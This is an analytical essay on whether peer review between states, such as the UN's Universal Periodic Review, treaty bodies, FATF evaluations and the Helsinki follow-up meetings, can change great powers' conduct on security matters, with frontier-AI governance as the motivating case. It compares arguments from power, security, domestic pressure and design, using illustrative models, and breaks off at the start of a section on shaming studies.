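# Limits of peer pressure on great powers and in national security matters

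## How states review one another and how to tell whether a review works

In peer review between states, governments or experts they appoint examine a state's conduct and publish non-binding findings or recommendations. Governments use it for human rights, money laundering and parts of arms and nuclear security. It relies on peer pressure. In theory, a government that hears public criticism from other governments and expects more will change its behaviour to avoid it. Because peer review is inexpensive and leaves every state free to make its own decisions, it is an obvious candidate for governing artificial intelligence. If states pledged to develop AI safely and agreed to review one another's pledges, would the reviews change the behaviour of the states that matter most?

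For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, those states are the United States and China. Both are great powers, which here means the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. This definition is crude, since it includes France and Britain while leaving out Germany, Japan and India. But the list is fixed, so nobody can adjust it to suit a result, and each of the five can veto any binding Security Council measure against it.

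### Four review procedures

The evidence on whether such reviews work comes from older subjects than AI, and mostly from four procedures.

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) is the UN Human Rights Council's review of every UN member's human rights record by other states. The Council, a body of 47 governments, set it up without a vote in June 2007 through a resolution titled *United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007). Fourteen states are reviewed at each session and 42 each year (UN News, 2019), so each state is reviewed about every four and a half years. Reviewers measure a state's record against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties it has joined and any voluntary pledges it has made. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Institution Building* (2007), the draft for the resolution, they also take account of the law of armed conflict where it applies,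 so the review can properly cover military conduct.

Reviewers start from three documents: a national report by the government, a compilation of UN bodies' findings, and a summary of submissions from civil society groups. The review takes place in a single session, which the UN Human Rights Council set at three and a half hours, including up to 70 minutes for the reviewed state. Any UN member may speak. For China's review in January 2024, 163 states signed up and each had 45 seconds, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaign group that follows the process. The government then either "supports" each recommendation or "notes" it, which means it does not accept it. It gives its reasons in an addendum of no more than 2,675 words, according to UPR Info's *Glossary*. The UN expects the state to carry out the recommendations it supported and encourages it to report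 halfway to its next review, which ISHR found China had never done. A state that does nothing can expect similar questions at that review.

Treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, each of which reviews states' compliance with one UN human rights treaty. The Human Rights Committee, for example, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The state sends a report, the experts question its delegation, and the committee adopts concluding observations, which UN Geneva (2006) described as a benchmark for the state's next report. *Factsheet UPR*, by FIACAT, a federation of Christian groups against torture, contrasts treaty bodies with the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which states do the reviewing and diplomatic considerations play a part.

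If a government fails to report for a long time, the committee may examine the state using whatever material is available, according to the UN Human Rights Committee (2009). Under rules adopted by the UN Human Rights Committee (2002), the session is public if the state sends a delegation and private otherwise. The committee examined Suriname without a report in October 2002 and later published its findings on the Gambia, which had also failed to submit one, as the UN Human Rights Committee (2007) recorded. After that, the committee can do little more. A special rapporteur writes to the state about the findings. When members discussed how to deal with governments that did not answer, one expert proposed asking the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to mention the non-cooperation in the papers for another review, the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), UN Geneva (2007) reported.

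The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. It grades countries through mutual evaluations, which it calls peer reviews by members from different countries. Assessors study a country's laws, visit the country, and exchange drafts with its officials. The country has to prove that its system works. FATF's plenary, the meeting of its members, then debates and adopts the report. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), a law firm's account of the latest evaluation of Canada, explains the two sets of grades. Assessors grade technical compliance, from compliant to non-compliant, by whether the country has the laws, institutions and powers that FATF recommends. They grade effectiveness, from high to low, by how well the system works in practice on each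 of 11 outcomes.

FATF differs from the human rights reviews in what follows a bad evaluation. In the procedures for its current round, FATF (2022) stated that follow-up should "apply sufficient peer pressure and accountability". Countries with good results report on their own progress, while experts check the progress of those in enhanced follow-up. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reported that this second group now includes the United States. FATF's summary of the procedures, amended in June 2026, gives countries three years to deal with their deficiencies before measures begin automatically (FATF, 2022). In the 2022 text, these measures were a mission to the country's ministers, then a formal public statement, and possibly suspension from membership. Under that text, a country could also face closer scrutiny for refusing to take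 part or to allow timely publication.

FATF can place the weakest performers on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have committed to an action plan with deadlines, according to FATF (2026). In October 2026 the blacklist held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF was calling on its members to take countermeasures against the first two, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*. Banks use both lists to judge the risk of doing business with a country, and Legal 500 notes that a listing can reduce foreign investment. Peer pressure here comes with leverage, meaning that critics can withhold something the criticised state needs.

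During the Cold War, states reviewed one another at the Helsinki follow-up meetings. Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had taken part in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which produced the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975). In the CSCE's *Follow-up to the Conference*, they undertook to hold a "thorough exchange of views" on how each had carried out the Act, which served as the standard for the review. A US government paper in the Ford Library describes the arrangement as a compromise after a debate over how permanent the follow-up should be. The first two meetings took place in Belgrade, from October 1977 to March 1978, and in Madrid, from November 1980 to September 1983, according to a chronology from the National Defense University, a US military college. Every state had an equal voice and a veto in negotiating the Act, according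 to the OSCE's *The Making of the Helsinki Final Act*. The reviews gave no grades, and a government that ignored its critics faced no penalty beyond having to meet them again.

### What counts as an effect

The force of a review is how far it moves the reviewed state through four steps: taking part, accepting recommendations, changing its law or policy, and changing its conduct. A state can stop after any step, so a claim that a review "works" means little unless it specifies which step is meant.

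Taking part in a review is the least demanding step, but it has some value because governments that attend have to prepare answers and give them in public. APC, a network of internet rights groups, noted that every state took part in the first cycle of the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), although they were not obliged to. The United States has since refused a review.

A state's acceptance rate can mislead because it counts easy and hard recommendations equally. Suppose a state receives 20 recommendations. Sixteen are to continue things it already does, such as building rural schools, and four are to release people whom its police hold without trial. The government supports the sixteen and notes the other four without supporting them, so its acceptance rate is 80%, but no prisoner goes free. If its allies add 20 more mild recommendations and the government supports those too, the rate rises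 to 36 out of 40, or 90%, and the prisoners are still held. A neighbour that supported only the four hard recommendations out of the original 20, and acted on them, would score 20% despite having changed much more.

In real reviews too, the share of recommendations a state accepts depends as much on what the reviewers ask for as on what the state is willing to do. ISHR warns that recommendations to "continue" something are mostly displays of political support, and that allies sometimes raise points at the reviewed government's request. In 2018 China accepted 284 of the 346 recommendations it received (82%), but it marked many of these as already implemented. ISHR says China broadly rejected those on arbitrary detention, the death penalty, UN access and the rights of Uyghurs and Tibetans. China accepted recommendations on the rights of gay and transgender people and then cracked down on groups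 that represent them. ISHR is a critic of Beijing and picks its examples accordingly, but the acceptance rate would have this weakness whichever examples it chose.

FATF grades a state's laws separately from their results, which reveals a similar gap between law and conduct. Canada has laws against money laundering, but its prosecutors often withdraw money laundering charges and seek convictions for the underlying crimes, which carry higher penalties. FATF criticised the low rate of successful prosecutions. The UPR has no comparable grade for results, so anyone who wants to know whether a state changed its conduct after a UPR has to consult other sources, such as treaty bodies, courts, journalists and campaign groups.

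A real change in conduct after a review does not prove that the review caused it. FATF rated Canada non-compliant on five recommendations in 2016 and on none in 2026. The review may well have caused this improvement, but Canada might have tightened its rules anyway, and FATF changed its assessment method between the two reports. The case that a review worked is stronger when the recommendation was specific, the government had resisted it before, and similar states that did not receive the same criticism did not change. Such evidence is rare. Observers can also wrongly conclude that a review failed, because a government may reject a recommendation in public and quietly carry it out two years later.

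### Two limits that look like one

Sceptics of peer review often say that great powers do not submit to it on matters of national security. This combines two separate claims, one about great powers and one about national security.

One possible limit on peer pressure is the power of the reviewed state. A great power depends less on its critics for aid, credit, trade or votes, so they have little leverage over it, and it may be able to punish them for speaking. If power is the real limit, we should see great powers ignore reviews on any subject, including schools and banks, and small states give way even on military matters.

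The other possible explanation is that the subject involves security. Governments keep military and intelligence work secret, fear that openness will help an enemy, and often add a security exclusion, a clause that keeps such work out of an agreement. If this is what blocks review, we would expect a small state to guard its army as closely as a great power does, and a great power to be fairly open to review of its banks.

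| | Ordinary subject, such as bank supervision | Security subject, such as military detention |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker state | Review should have some force on either account | Review should fail if security is the limit |
| Great power | Review should fail if power is the limit | Review should fail on either account |

The best-known failures belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Both explanations predict them, so they are the least useful cases for telling the two apart. Frontier AI in the United States and China belongs in the same cell, and how to design a review of AI pledges depends on which explanation is right. If security is the obstacle, negotiators could separate civilian AI development from military development and review the civilian side. If power is the obstacle, separating them would help little, and negotiators would have to find something that the United States and China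 want from the other participants.

One comparison that could help holds the subject constant and sets strong states beside weak ones. FATF is well suited to this because it applies the same standards to all its members. In October 2026 it took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco off the grey list after they had completed their action plans. A researcher could check whether great powers with comparable gaps in their rules close them too. But a poor state may ignore a review because it lacks the staff to respond. The Human Rights Committee's experts had this problem in mind in 2007, when one of them suggested helping countries that struggled to produce their reports. Counting every weak state that fails to act as defiant would make great powers look more cooperative by comparison than they are.

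The other comparison is between security subjects and other subjects within the same state. The UPR allows this because a government answers recommendations on schools and on military detention in the same document, under the same rules. Secrecy makes the comparison difficult, since outsiders can visit a school but seldom a military prison, and so may not be able to tell whether the prison has changed. The recommendations also need to be about equally demanding, or the comparison will only show that governments prefer easy requests.

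Comparing how one great power behaves in FATF and in the UPR cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the penalty, because both differ between the two reviews. If the United States did more in response to FATF's assessors than to the Human Rights Council, the reason could be that money laundering affects its security less than detention does, or that FATF publishes lists of deficient countries and the Council does not.

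## The case that great powers and defence ministries can ignore review

Scholars who doubt that outside pressure can move powerful states or defence ministries wrote mostly about treaties, not peer review. Their arguments apply to reviews too, because neither treaties nor reviews have a police force to enforce them.

### The argument from power

The law professors Goldsmith and Posner (2005) argued in *The Limits of International Law* that international law results from states pursuing their interests and does not lead them to act against those interests. They reasoned that a fairly neutral authority enforces the law within a country, while international law depends on other governments, which will enforce it only when it suits them. In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), they doubted that such enforcement can constrain powerful states. They expect these states to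 break rules that no longer serve them, and the rules to change as a result. Their examples include China ignoring a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea and the United States disabling the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

Goldsmith and Posner expect agreements to last when each side gains by keeping them, and they think non-binding ones can work for the same reason. On this account, a review fails when the reviewed government gains nothing by following the recommendations, whether or not they are binding. Human rights reviews are especially prone to this problem. A government can get lower tariffs in return for lowering its own, but it gets little from its reviewers for freeing political prisoners, and no single reviewer has much reason to take on the burden of making it act.

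One reply is that a government that ignores its commitments loses its reputation, which makes other states less willing to deal with it. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, think this cost is usually small because states have several reputations. If a teenager you have known for years fails to build your website, you may doubt his programming but still trust him to look after your house. Similarly, a state that breaks one agreement damages its reputation only for agreements that have similar costs and that it values equally or less. If a small state cheats a major partner, other states therefore have reason to expect it to cheat minor partners too, but they learn little about how a great power treats major partners when it disappoints a minor one.

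Criticism can also harm the critic. Abram and Antonia Chayes, legal scholars quoted in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), warned that a government may later need the support of the state it punishes, and that sanctions tend to work better against poor and politically weak countries. Their warnings are more convincing because they were optimists who thought that states generally keep their agreements without punishment. A great power can also reward governments that defend it, as China's diplomats do in Geneva. Even other great powers may hold back. NIPP (2026), a US policy institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington rarely acts on its opponents' violations because it wants to keep the arms control process going.

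Downs and colleagues also attributed the good record that the Chayeses described to states mostly signing agreements that require little of them. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, each must be ready to punish cheating for two periods to sustain a cut of 5%. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the violation.

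They found that arms control agreements were similarly shallow. The first US–Soviet strategic arms agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and the second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. A good record of compliance can therefore mislead in the same way as a high acceptance rate in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR).

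This argument fits later treaties less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles, and the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%, although neither provided for punishing violators. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This reply is more convincing for START, signed in 1991, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

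### The argument from security

The argument from security applies to weak states as well as powerful ones. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, started from the problem that when one state makes itself safer, it tends to make others less safe. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being cheated does them little harm and cheating gains them little. They are also more likely to cooperate when defenders have the advantage over attackers and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Where these conditions are missing, a government that follows a recommendation to restrain its forces risks a great deal if its rival does not do the same.

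In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Charles Lipson (1984) asked why governments cooperate so much more over trade and money than over security, even though no world government polices either. Drawing on Jervis, he noted that cooperation is easiest when a state loses little if others cheat but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. He thought this was more common in economic affairs. A government that discovers a secret steel subsidy can put a tariff on the steel, but one that discovers a secret missile programme may be too late to catch up.

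Reviewers could reduce this danger by checking that rivals comply too, but inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes this trade-off between transparency and security.

In their model, a "builder" could secretly acquire new weapons and a "monitor" wants to prevent this. They agree that the builder will not try, in exchange for a reward that it loses if the monitor catches it. The builder has no reason to cheat if:

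δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *k* is the cost of trying to build the weapons, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *G* is the gain if it does. *S* is the largest reward the monitor can offer, and τ is the chance that it detects an attempt that has not succeeded. The discount factor δ makes future gains and losses count for less than present ones. The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

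Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is one in five, and that there is no discounting. Cheating then has an expected gain of 7, so the monitor has to detect at least 62.5% of the attempts that have not succeeded. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement limits how much the monitor can learn, so that it does not come to prefer attacking or arming to keeping the deal. If the builder can safely allow only enough access for a 50% detection rate, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

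Britain had this problem between the world wars. Inspections could have verified limits on armies and air forces, but the Admiralty feared inspectors would learn how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The naval powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Yet as Downs and colleagues recount, the US carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size. The United States missed most of Japan's violations. Information helps only if some government is willing to act on it, and for domestic political reasons the United States did little about the violations it knew of.

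Iraq is a better case for separating the two arguments, because it was a weak state under heavy sanctions. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran both his personal security and the concealment of weapons. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for an explanation given in other accounts, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed. On their reading, pressure got Iraq to suspend its programmes but could not make it reveal enough to prove that it had.

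The INF Treaty is evidence that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not safely accept them itself, and the final inspections were more limited. At a missile factory, a sensor could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect its strength. Vaynman has since argued that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

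The trade-off is harder to reduce when a technology has both civilian and military uses, because inspectors have to look more closely to tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both uses to some degree, and that governments do not want to give up the civilian ones. Peer review exposes fewer secrets than an inspection when the reviewed government writes its own report, but the reviewers also learn less.

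Governments also claim the right to judge what their own security requires. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, Kinzelbach and Lehmann's survey of research on public criticism, lists security among the standard justifications for human rights violations. Goldsmith and Posner wrote in 2021 that the United States had stretched the self-defence exception to the UN Charter's ban on force so far that it nullified the ban. Reviewers have difficulty disputing a security claim when they cannot see the intelligence behind it.

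### When ignoring a review costs more than complying

The two arguments can be combined into a simple condition that a state changes course when it expects to lose more by ignoring a review than by complying. This is an illustration, not a finding by any of these scholars. The losses from ignoring a review can come from other governments, markets, the state's own public and courts, and rivals that retaliate in kind.

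In three hypothetical reviews, reviewers make three requests: that a small aid recipient stop detaining journalists without trial, that a great power set up a register of company owners, and that the same great power open a weapons laboratory to outside experts. All the numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Small aid recipient, detention | Great power, company register | Great power, weapons laboratory |
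|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected loss from other governments | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss from markets | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Expected loss from its public and courts | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Expected loss from rivals' retaliation | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total expected loss** | **45** | **30** | **20** |
| **Cost of complying** | **20** | **25** | **110** |
| **Result** | Complies | Complies | Ignores the review |

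Each expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The aid recipient, for example, sees a 30% chance of losing aid worth 100, so its expected loss of aid is 30. It complies mainly because of its donors.

The great power has almost nothing to fear from other governments over the company register. It complies because its own public and courts care about the matter. If they did not, its expected losses would fall from 30 to 15, and it would ignore the review.

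For the weapons laboratory, complying carries an expected loss of 110, made up of 10 for disruption and 100 for a 20% chance that a rival exploits what it learns, at a loss of 500. Even if critics doubled every expected loss from refusing, the total would be only 40. But if a safer form of inspection cut the chance of exploitation to 1%, the expected loss from complying would fall to 15 and the great power would accept.

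The condition assumes that a government calculates as a single actor and knows the odds, which real governments do not. It also leaves out persuasion. Officials who come to agree with a recommendation may no longer see complying as a burden.

### What would prove the sceptics wrong

According to the argument from power, great powers follow demanding recommendations only when complying already suits them. The clearest evidence against this would be a case in which a great power made a burdensome change after a review, although it had previously resisted the change and its critics could withhold little that it needed. Kinzelbach and Lehmann conclude that public criticism works on both economically weak and economically strong states, which would count against the argument if the underlying studies are sound.

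Sceptics can dismiss almost any such evidence by saying afterwards that the change must have been in the state's interest. Some critics complained that Goldsmith and Posner's idea of state interest was too flexible in this way. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to establish what the government wanted before the review, from its earlier statements, budgets or votes. They also have to decide whether pressure from voters and courts counts as part of the state's interest. Goldsmith and Posner allow that domestic politics shapes that interest, so a great power that gave way to its own courts would refute the simpler claim that great powers can ignore review, but not Goldsmith and Posner's argument.

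If the security argument is right, states will guard information about their armies more closely than information about their banks, and military reviews will succeed mainly where outsiders can already see the facts or where inspectors can check them without learning much else. A state with a dangerous rival would contradict the argument if it gave reviewers militarily useful secrets without getting the same access in return. If governments refused review even where it threatened no secrets, they might be using security as an excuse to avoid embarrassment, as Soviet leaders suspected their own military of doing.

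## The case that review can still reach them

Scholars who are more hopeful about review look beyond what other governments can do to a great power. Some think people inside the reviewed state can apply the pressure, and others think the pressure depends on how negotiators design the review.

### Pressure from inside

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink made the best-known version of the domestic argument in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). In their "boomerang" theory, as E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, local activists whose own government blocks them turn to international campaign groups. Those groups rally foreign governments or international institutions, which put pressure on the government blocking the activists.

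A state that has no leverage over the country under review can still help put an answer on record that people there can use. Suppose a lawyer cannot find out where the police are holding her clients. She sends her evidence to a campaign group, which includes it in a submission to the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), and another state asks about it in Geneva. If the government's delegation gives an answer that differs from what the interior ministry told parliament, a legislator can ask why. A reforming official can cite the resulting recommendation in an argument with colleagues.

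### The spiral model and where it can break

Sikkink, Thomas Risse and Stephen Ropp extended the boomerang into a "spiral model" in 1999, then revised it in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013). In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction and overview*, Risse and Ropp describe five phases in which a repressive government may come to respect human rights through a mix of calculated concessions, argument and habit.

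The first phase is repression. So little information gets out that opponents cannot convince the country's leaders they need to deny anything, and this phase tends to last a long time. A secret programme can stay in this phase even in a democracy, as US interrogation of terrorism suspects did for a time after 2001. Nobody can raise such a programme at a review until someone leaks the facts or an investigator finds them.

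Once campaigners have enough evidence to involve foreign governments, the accused government denies the charge and disputes anyone's right to make it. Risse and Ropp consider even an outraged denial important, because any exchange with critics makes persuasion possible. But a government can avoid the exchange by refusing to comment on intelligence matters. A great power can also use the exchange to change the standard it is judged by. Dukalskis (2022) studied how China promotes "counter-norms", rival ideas of human rights, from within the UN Human Rights Council. If the states that review China adopt those ideas, the exchange has changed their views more than China's.

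In the third phase, the government makes tactical concessions to quiet its critics, such as releasing a few prisoners, tolerating larger demonstrations or signing a treaty. It expects to lose little by these steps, but they help domestic groups organise quickly, and it then has to choose between harsher repression and larger concessions. A closed state can stop the process here by choosing repression. China's responses to its critics had broadly reached this phase by 2003. Yet Made in China Journal's *China's Human Rights Lawyers* finds that only a tiny number of people there actively hold the party-state to its promises, and that the party-state persecutes them. A concession over a secret programme may mobilise nobody, because the people with most reason to object may not know it exists.

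Risse and Ropp say human rights norms gain "prescriptive status" when a government ratifies treaties, changes its laws, sets up human rights institutions and routinely refers to the norms. This roughly matches the third step in the force of a review, which is a change in law or policy. The government can still exempt its security services from the new laws, and judges may be unwilling to examine secret evidence.

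The final phase is a lasting change in conduct, which Risse and Ropp attribute to local reformers who use international support to defeat their domestic opponents. Reformers must be able to see whether conduct has changed. They often can't see inside a closed prison or a classified laboratory, so the process can stop with a good law and no change in practice.

The original researchers tested the model by pairing successes and failures in several regions. The successes were Chile, South Africa, the Philippines, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the harder cases included Guatemala, Kenya and Indonesia. None of these is a great power, which Risse and Ropp list among the weaknesses of the original work. Poland and Czechoslovakia also changed as Soviet control collapsed, so domestic activists were not the only cause. The model also assumed that a core of democracies respected human rights and could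 teach others to do so. That assumption was undermined when the United States under George W. Bush failed to comply with the ban on torture. The 2013 book extended the research to the United States and China, but its opening chapter still describes China as resisting human rights pressure.

### Who can use a review at home

There is broader evidence for the domestic argument in research on treaties. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), combined statistics with case studies and concluded that ratifying human rights treaties improves conduct on average, including on torture and the rights of women and children. Humanity's *Simmons, social mobilization, and the civil rights movement*, a critical essay, lists her four reasons why ratification may help a domestic movement:

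- It commits the government in advance to hear claims based on the treaty.
- It may enlarge the movement's base.
- It may provide intangible resources.
- It may add new tools, including claims that lawyers can bring to court.

The essay's objection is that Simmons infers these effects largely from statistics, with a few supporting narratives. Her model for mobilisation is the US civil rights movement, which won its main legislative victories before the UN adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966. The movement is good evidence that mobilisation can change a great power, but it cannot show what ratifying that treaty would have added.

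Other quantitative researchers have found that ratification alone does not produce compliance, and some have suggested that violations became more severe afterwards. Risse and Ropp reply that the findings converge when researchers account for other conditions, such as regime type. Simmons found the improvement especially in countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. *Mobilizing Civil Rights* (2023) offers a likely reason, which is that rights improve where people have both the motive and the means to voice their demands. People in a stable autocracy lack the means, while most people in a stable democracy already have the rights in question.

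That pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to influence great powers through their own citizens. China is a stable autocracy, and the United States, Britain and France have been stable democracies for most of the time since 1945. Some people in a stable democracy, such as foreigners in military detention, still have a strong motive to object, but they cannot vote and may not have access to a lawyer. A UPR recommendation is also less useful to them than a ratified treaty, because courts have no duty to apply it.

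China is the hardest test for this argument. In *Rights Beyond Borders*, Rosemary Foot, a scholar of international relations, traces China's gradual engagement with human rights norms. She covers the growth of outside attention from 1976, the aftermath of the Tiananmen killings in June 1989, a shift to multilateral bodies from 1992 and a turn from public exposure to private dialogue from 1996. In *Chinese power and the idea of a responsible state*, Foot recalls that Maoist China had appeared to be a revolutionary challenger to the norms of global order. *China and the global reach of human rights* charts China's change from a pariah on human rights to an active participant in their governance, which it now also shapes.

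This history is good evidence that outsiders can draw a great power into a discussion it once rejected. It is much stronger evidence for the first two steps of a review's influence, taking part and accepting recommendations, than for a change in conduct. A government can learn to use the language of human rights to defend itself or to rewrite the standard.

### Pressure through design

A review may depend less on activists if ignoring it has automatic consequences. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argued that markets impose such consequences for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Banks and investors may restrict a poorly rated country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply.

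Her argument answers one of Goldsmith and Posner's objections, that individual reviewers have little reason to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Banks avoid a risky country for their own benefit, and a great power would find it hard to retaliate against thousands of separate lending decisions. But Morse's argument requires that the assessor be credible and that the reviewed states compete for capital. A state whose own banks and investors dominate the market has less to fear than one that borrows from them.

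Researchers dispute whether markets explain FATF's influence at all. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) reported results that, like some earlier findings, cast doubt on the market explanation. Their conference paper was still in progress, so it does not refute Morse. If they are right, governments may be responding to something other than lost investment, and similar lists in another field might work even without market pressure.

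Grades may also work through reputation. In *Politics by number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied the *Trafficking in Persons Report*, in which the US State Department grades other countries every year. They found that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime when the report included them, and also when it placed them on a "watch list", a warning that they may fall to the lowest grade. The United States could also impose sanctions, but had so far made little use of them, according to Duke Sanford School's *Scorecard Diplomacy*. In a later article, Kelley and Simmons argued that public ratings are powerful mainly because they invite repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation.

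These results concern changes in law, which may not change conduct. The grades also came from the United States, a great power whose diplomats could offer grants and apply pressure in private. The United States might not respond the same way to a low grade from another country. A dismissive or defiant public can also make it easier for a government to reject a foreign grade.

Valentina Carraro, a political scientist, has studied how officials involved in UN human rights reviews judge them. In *A double-edged sword*, she concluded that the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) succeeds in pressing states to comply, although many think it unfair to certain groups of states. According to *How do international institutions influence human rights compliance?*, PoliSciData's summary of her later comparison of the UPR with the treaty bodies, the UPR is better at generating peer and public pressure, while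 treaty bodies are better at helping states learn and at giving an accurate picture of their performance. These judgements come from people who take part in the reviews and may overestimate their own influence.

If those judgements are sound, replacing diplomats with technical experts would make a review more accurate but might also make it easier to ignore. FATF uses both assessors and governments to try to make its reviews accurate and hard to ignore. Another option is to run two separate reviews, but Leiden University's *When recommendations collide* notes that the UPR and the treaty bodies often repeat and sometimes contradict each other. Carraro (2025) argued that overlapping reviews strengthen each other when they remain credible and states behave less strategically. A state behaving strategically could, for instance, carry out the milder of two recommendations and claim to have satisfied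 both bodies.

For security matters, the most promising design is reciprocity, in which each state accepts review or inspection because it gets the same access to its rivals. In the earlier invented example, a great power expected to lose 20 by keeping experts out of its weapons laboratory and 110 by letting them in, including 100 from the risk that a rival would exploit what it learned. Suppose that refusing also means giving up access to the rival's laboratory, which is worth 50. The expected loss from refusing rises to 70, which is still less than 110, so the great power still refuses. If a more limited inspection halves the chance of exploitation, the expected loss from letting the experts in falls to 60, and the great power accepts.

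However, the same limits apply to the experts the great power sends to its rival. If they learn so little that their access is worth only 25, the expected loss from refusing falls to 45 and the great power keeps its laboratory closed. Negotiators therefore need a method that hides most of what a rival could exploit but little of what the rival has to check, as the factory sensors did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

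### Six questions of fact

The arguments from power, security, domestic pressure and design lead to different predictions on six questions.

| Question | Power | Security | Domestic pressure | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does dependence on critics explain success? | Yes, on all subjects | Only on ordinary subjects | Less than strong courts and free campaigners do | Less than dependence on markets or on access to rivals |
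| Do great powers respond differently from weaker states to the same review? | Yes, they change less | No, if the subject is equally sensitive | Open states change more than closed ones, whatever their power | Only if they have less to lose under its rules |
| Can great powers block a review? | Yes, through votes, rewards and threats | Any state can, by withholding information | They can block it abroad, but open ones cannot silence critics at home | Less easily if it runs automatically and experts do the assessing |
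| Is refusal costly? | Hardly at all for a great power | Less costly than exposing secrets | Yes, if voters or courts object | Yes, if the rules attach a penalty |
| Does security conduct ever change? | In great powers, only when it already suits them | Rarely, and mostly where change exposes little | Yes, if the facts come out and courts or legislators act | Yes, if inspections are safe and rivals accept them too |
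| Do economic consequences or reciprocity alter the result? | Only if they change what the great power gains | Reciprocity can, but economic consequences seldom do | They help but are not essential | Yes, they often decide it |

An average across all great powers could hide the answer to the second question. If the United States changed its conduct after a review and China did not, the average would suggest that great powers respond weakly, but the difference between the two countries would support the domestic argument.

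Attempts to block a review are harder to explain with the argument from power than they first appear, because a government that can safely ignore criticism has little reason to use up favours to prevent it. If a great power lobbies hard to stop a debate, it probably expects the criticism to do some harm, at home or to its standing abroad. A small effort would be much weaker evidence, since diplomats may object to criticism out of routine.

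The evidence on security conduct is the easiest to misread, because a leak, a court case and a UN review may all come within a few years. If a government changes its conduct after all three, the change supports the domestic argument only if someone at home used the review, for instance by citing its findings in court or in a legislature. Otherwise the leak or the court case might have been enough without the review.

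## Does criticism work mainly on weak and aid-dependent states?

If criticism works only when critics have leverage, it should change the conduct of governments that rely partly on foreign aid and have little effect on others. Political scientists have tested parts of this claim with data on many countries. Most of the data concern shaming, which is public criticism of a named state's conduct by governments, international bodies or campaign groups. The results apply only roughly to peer review, which is gentler because the reviewed government takes part and can reply.

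### What governments do after criticism

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first worldwide statistical study of the question, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She tracked criticism in Amnesty International's reports and press releases, human rights articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council later replaced. Her main measure, which ran from 0 to 3, counted how many of these three sources criticised a country in a given year.

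She then looked at the country's record a year later on two scales. The first, from 0 to 8, measures political terror (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment). The second, from 0 to 6, measures violations of political rights, such as abuses of the electoral process.

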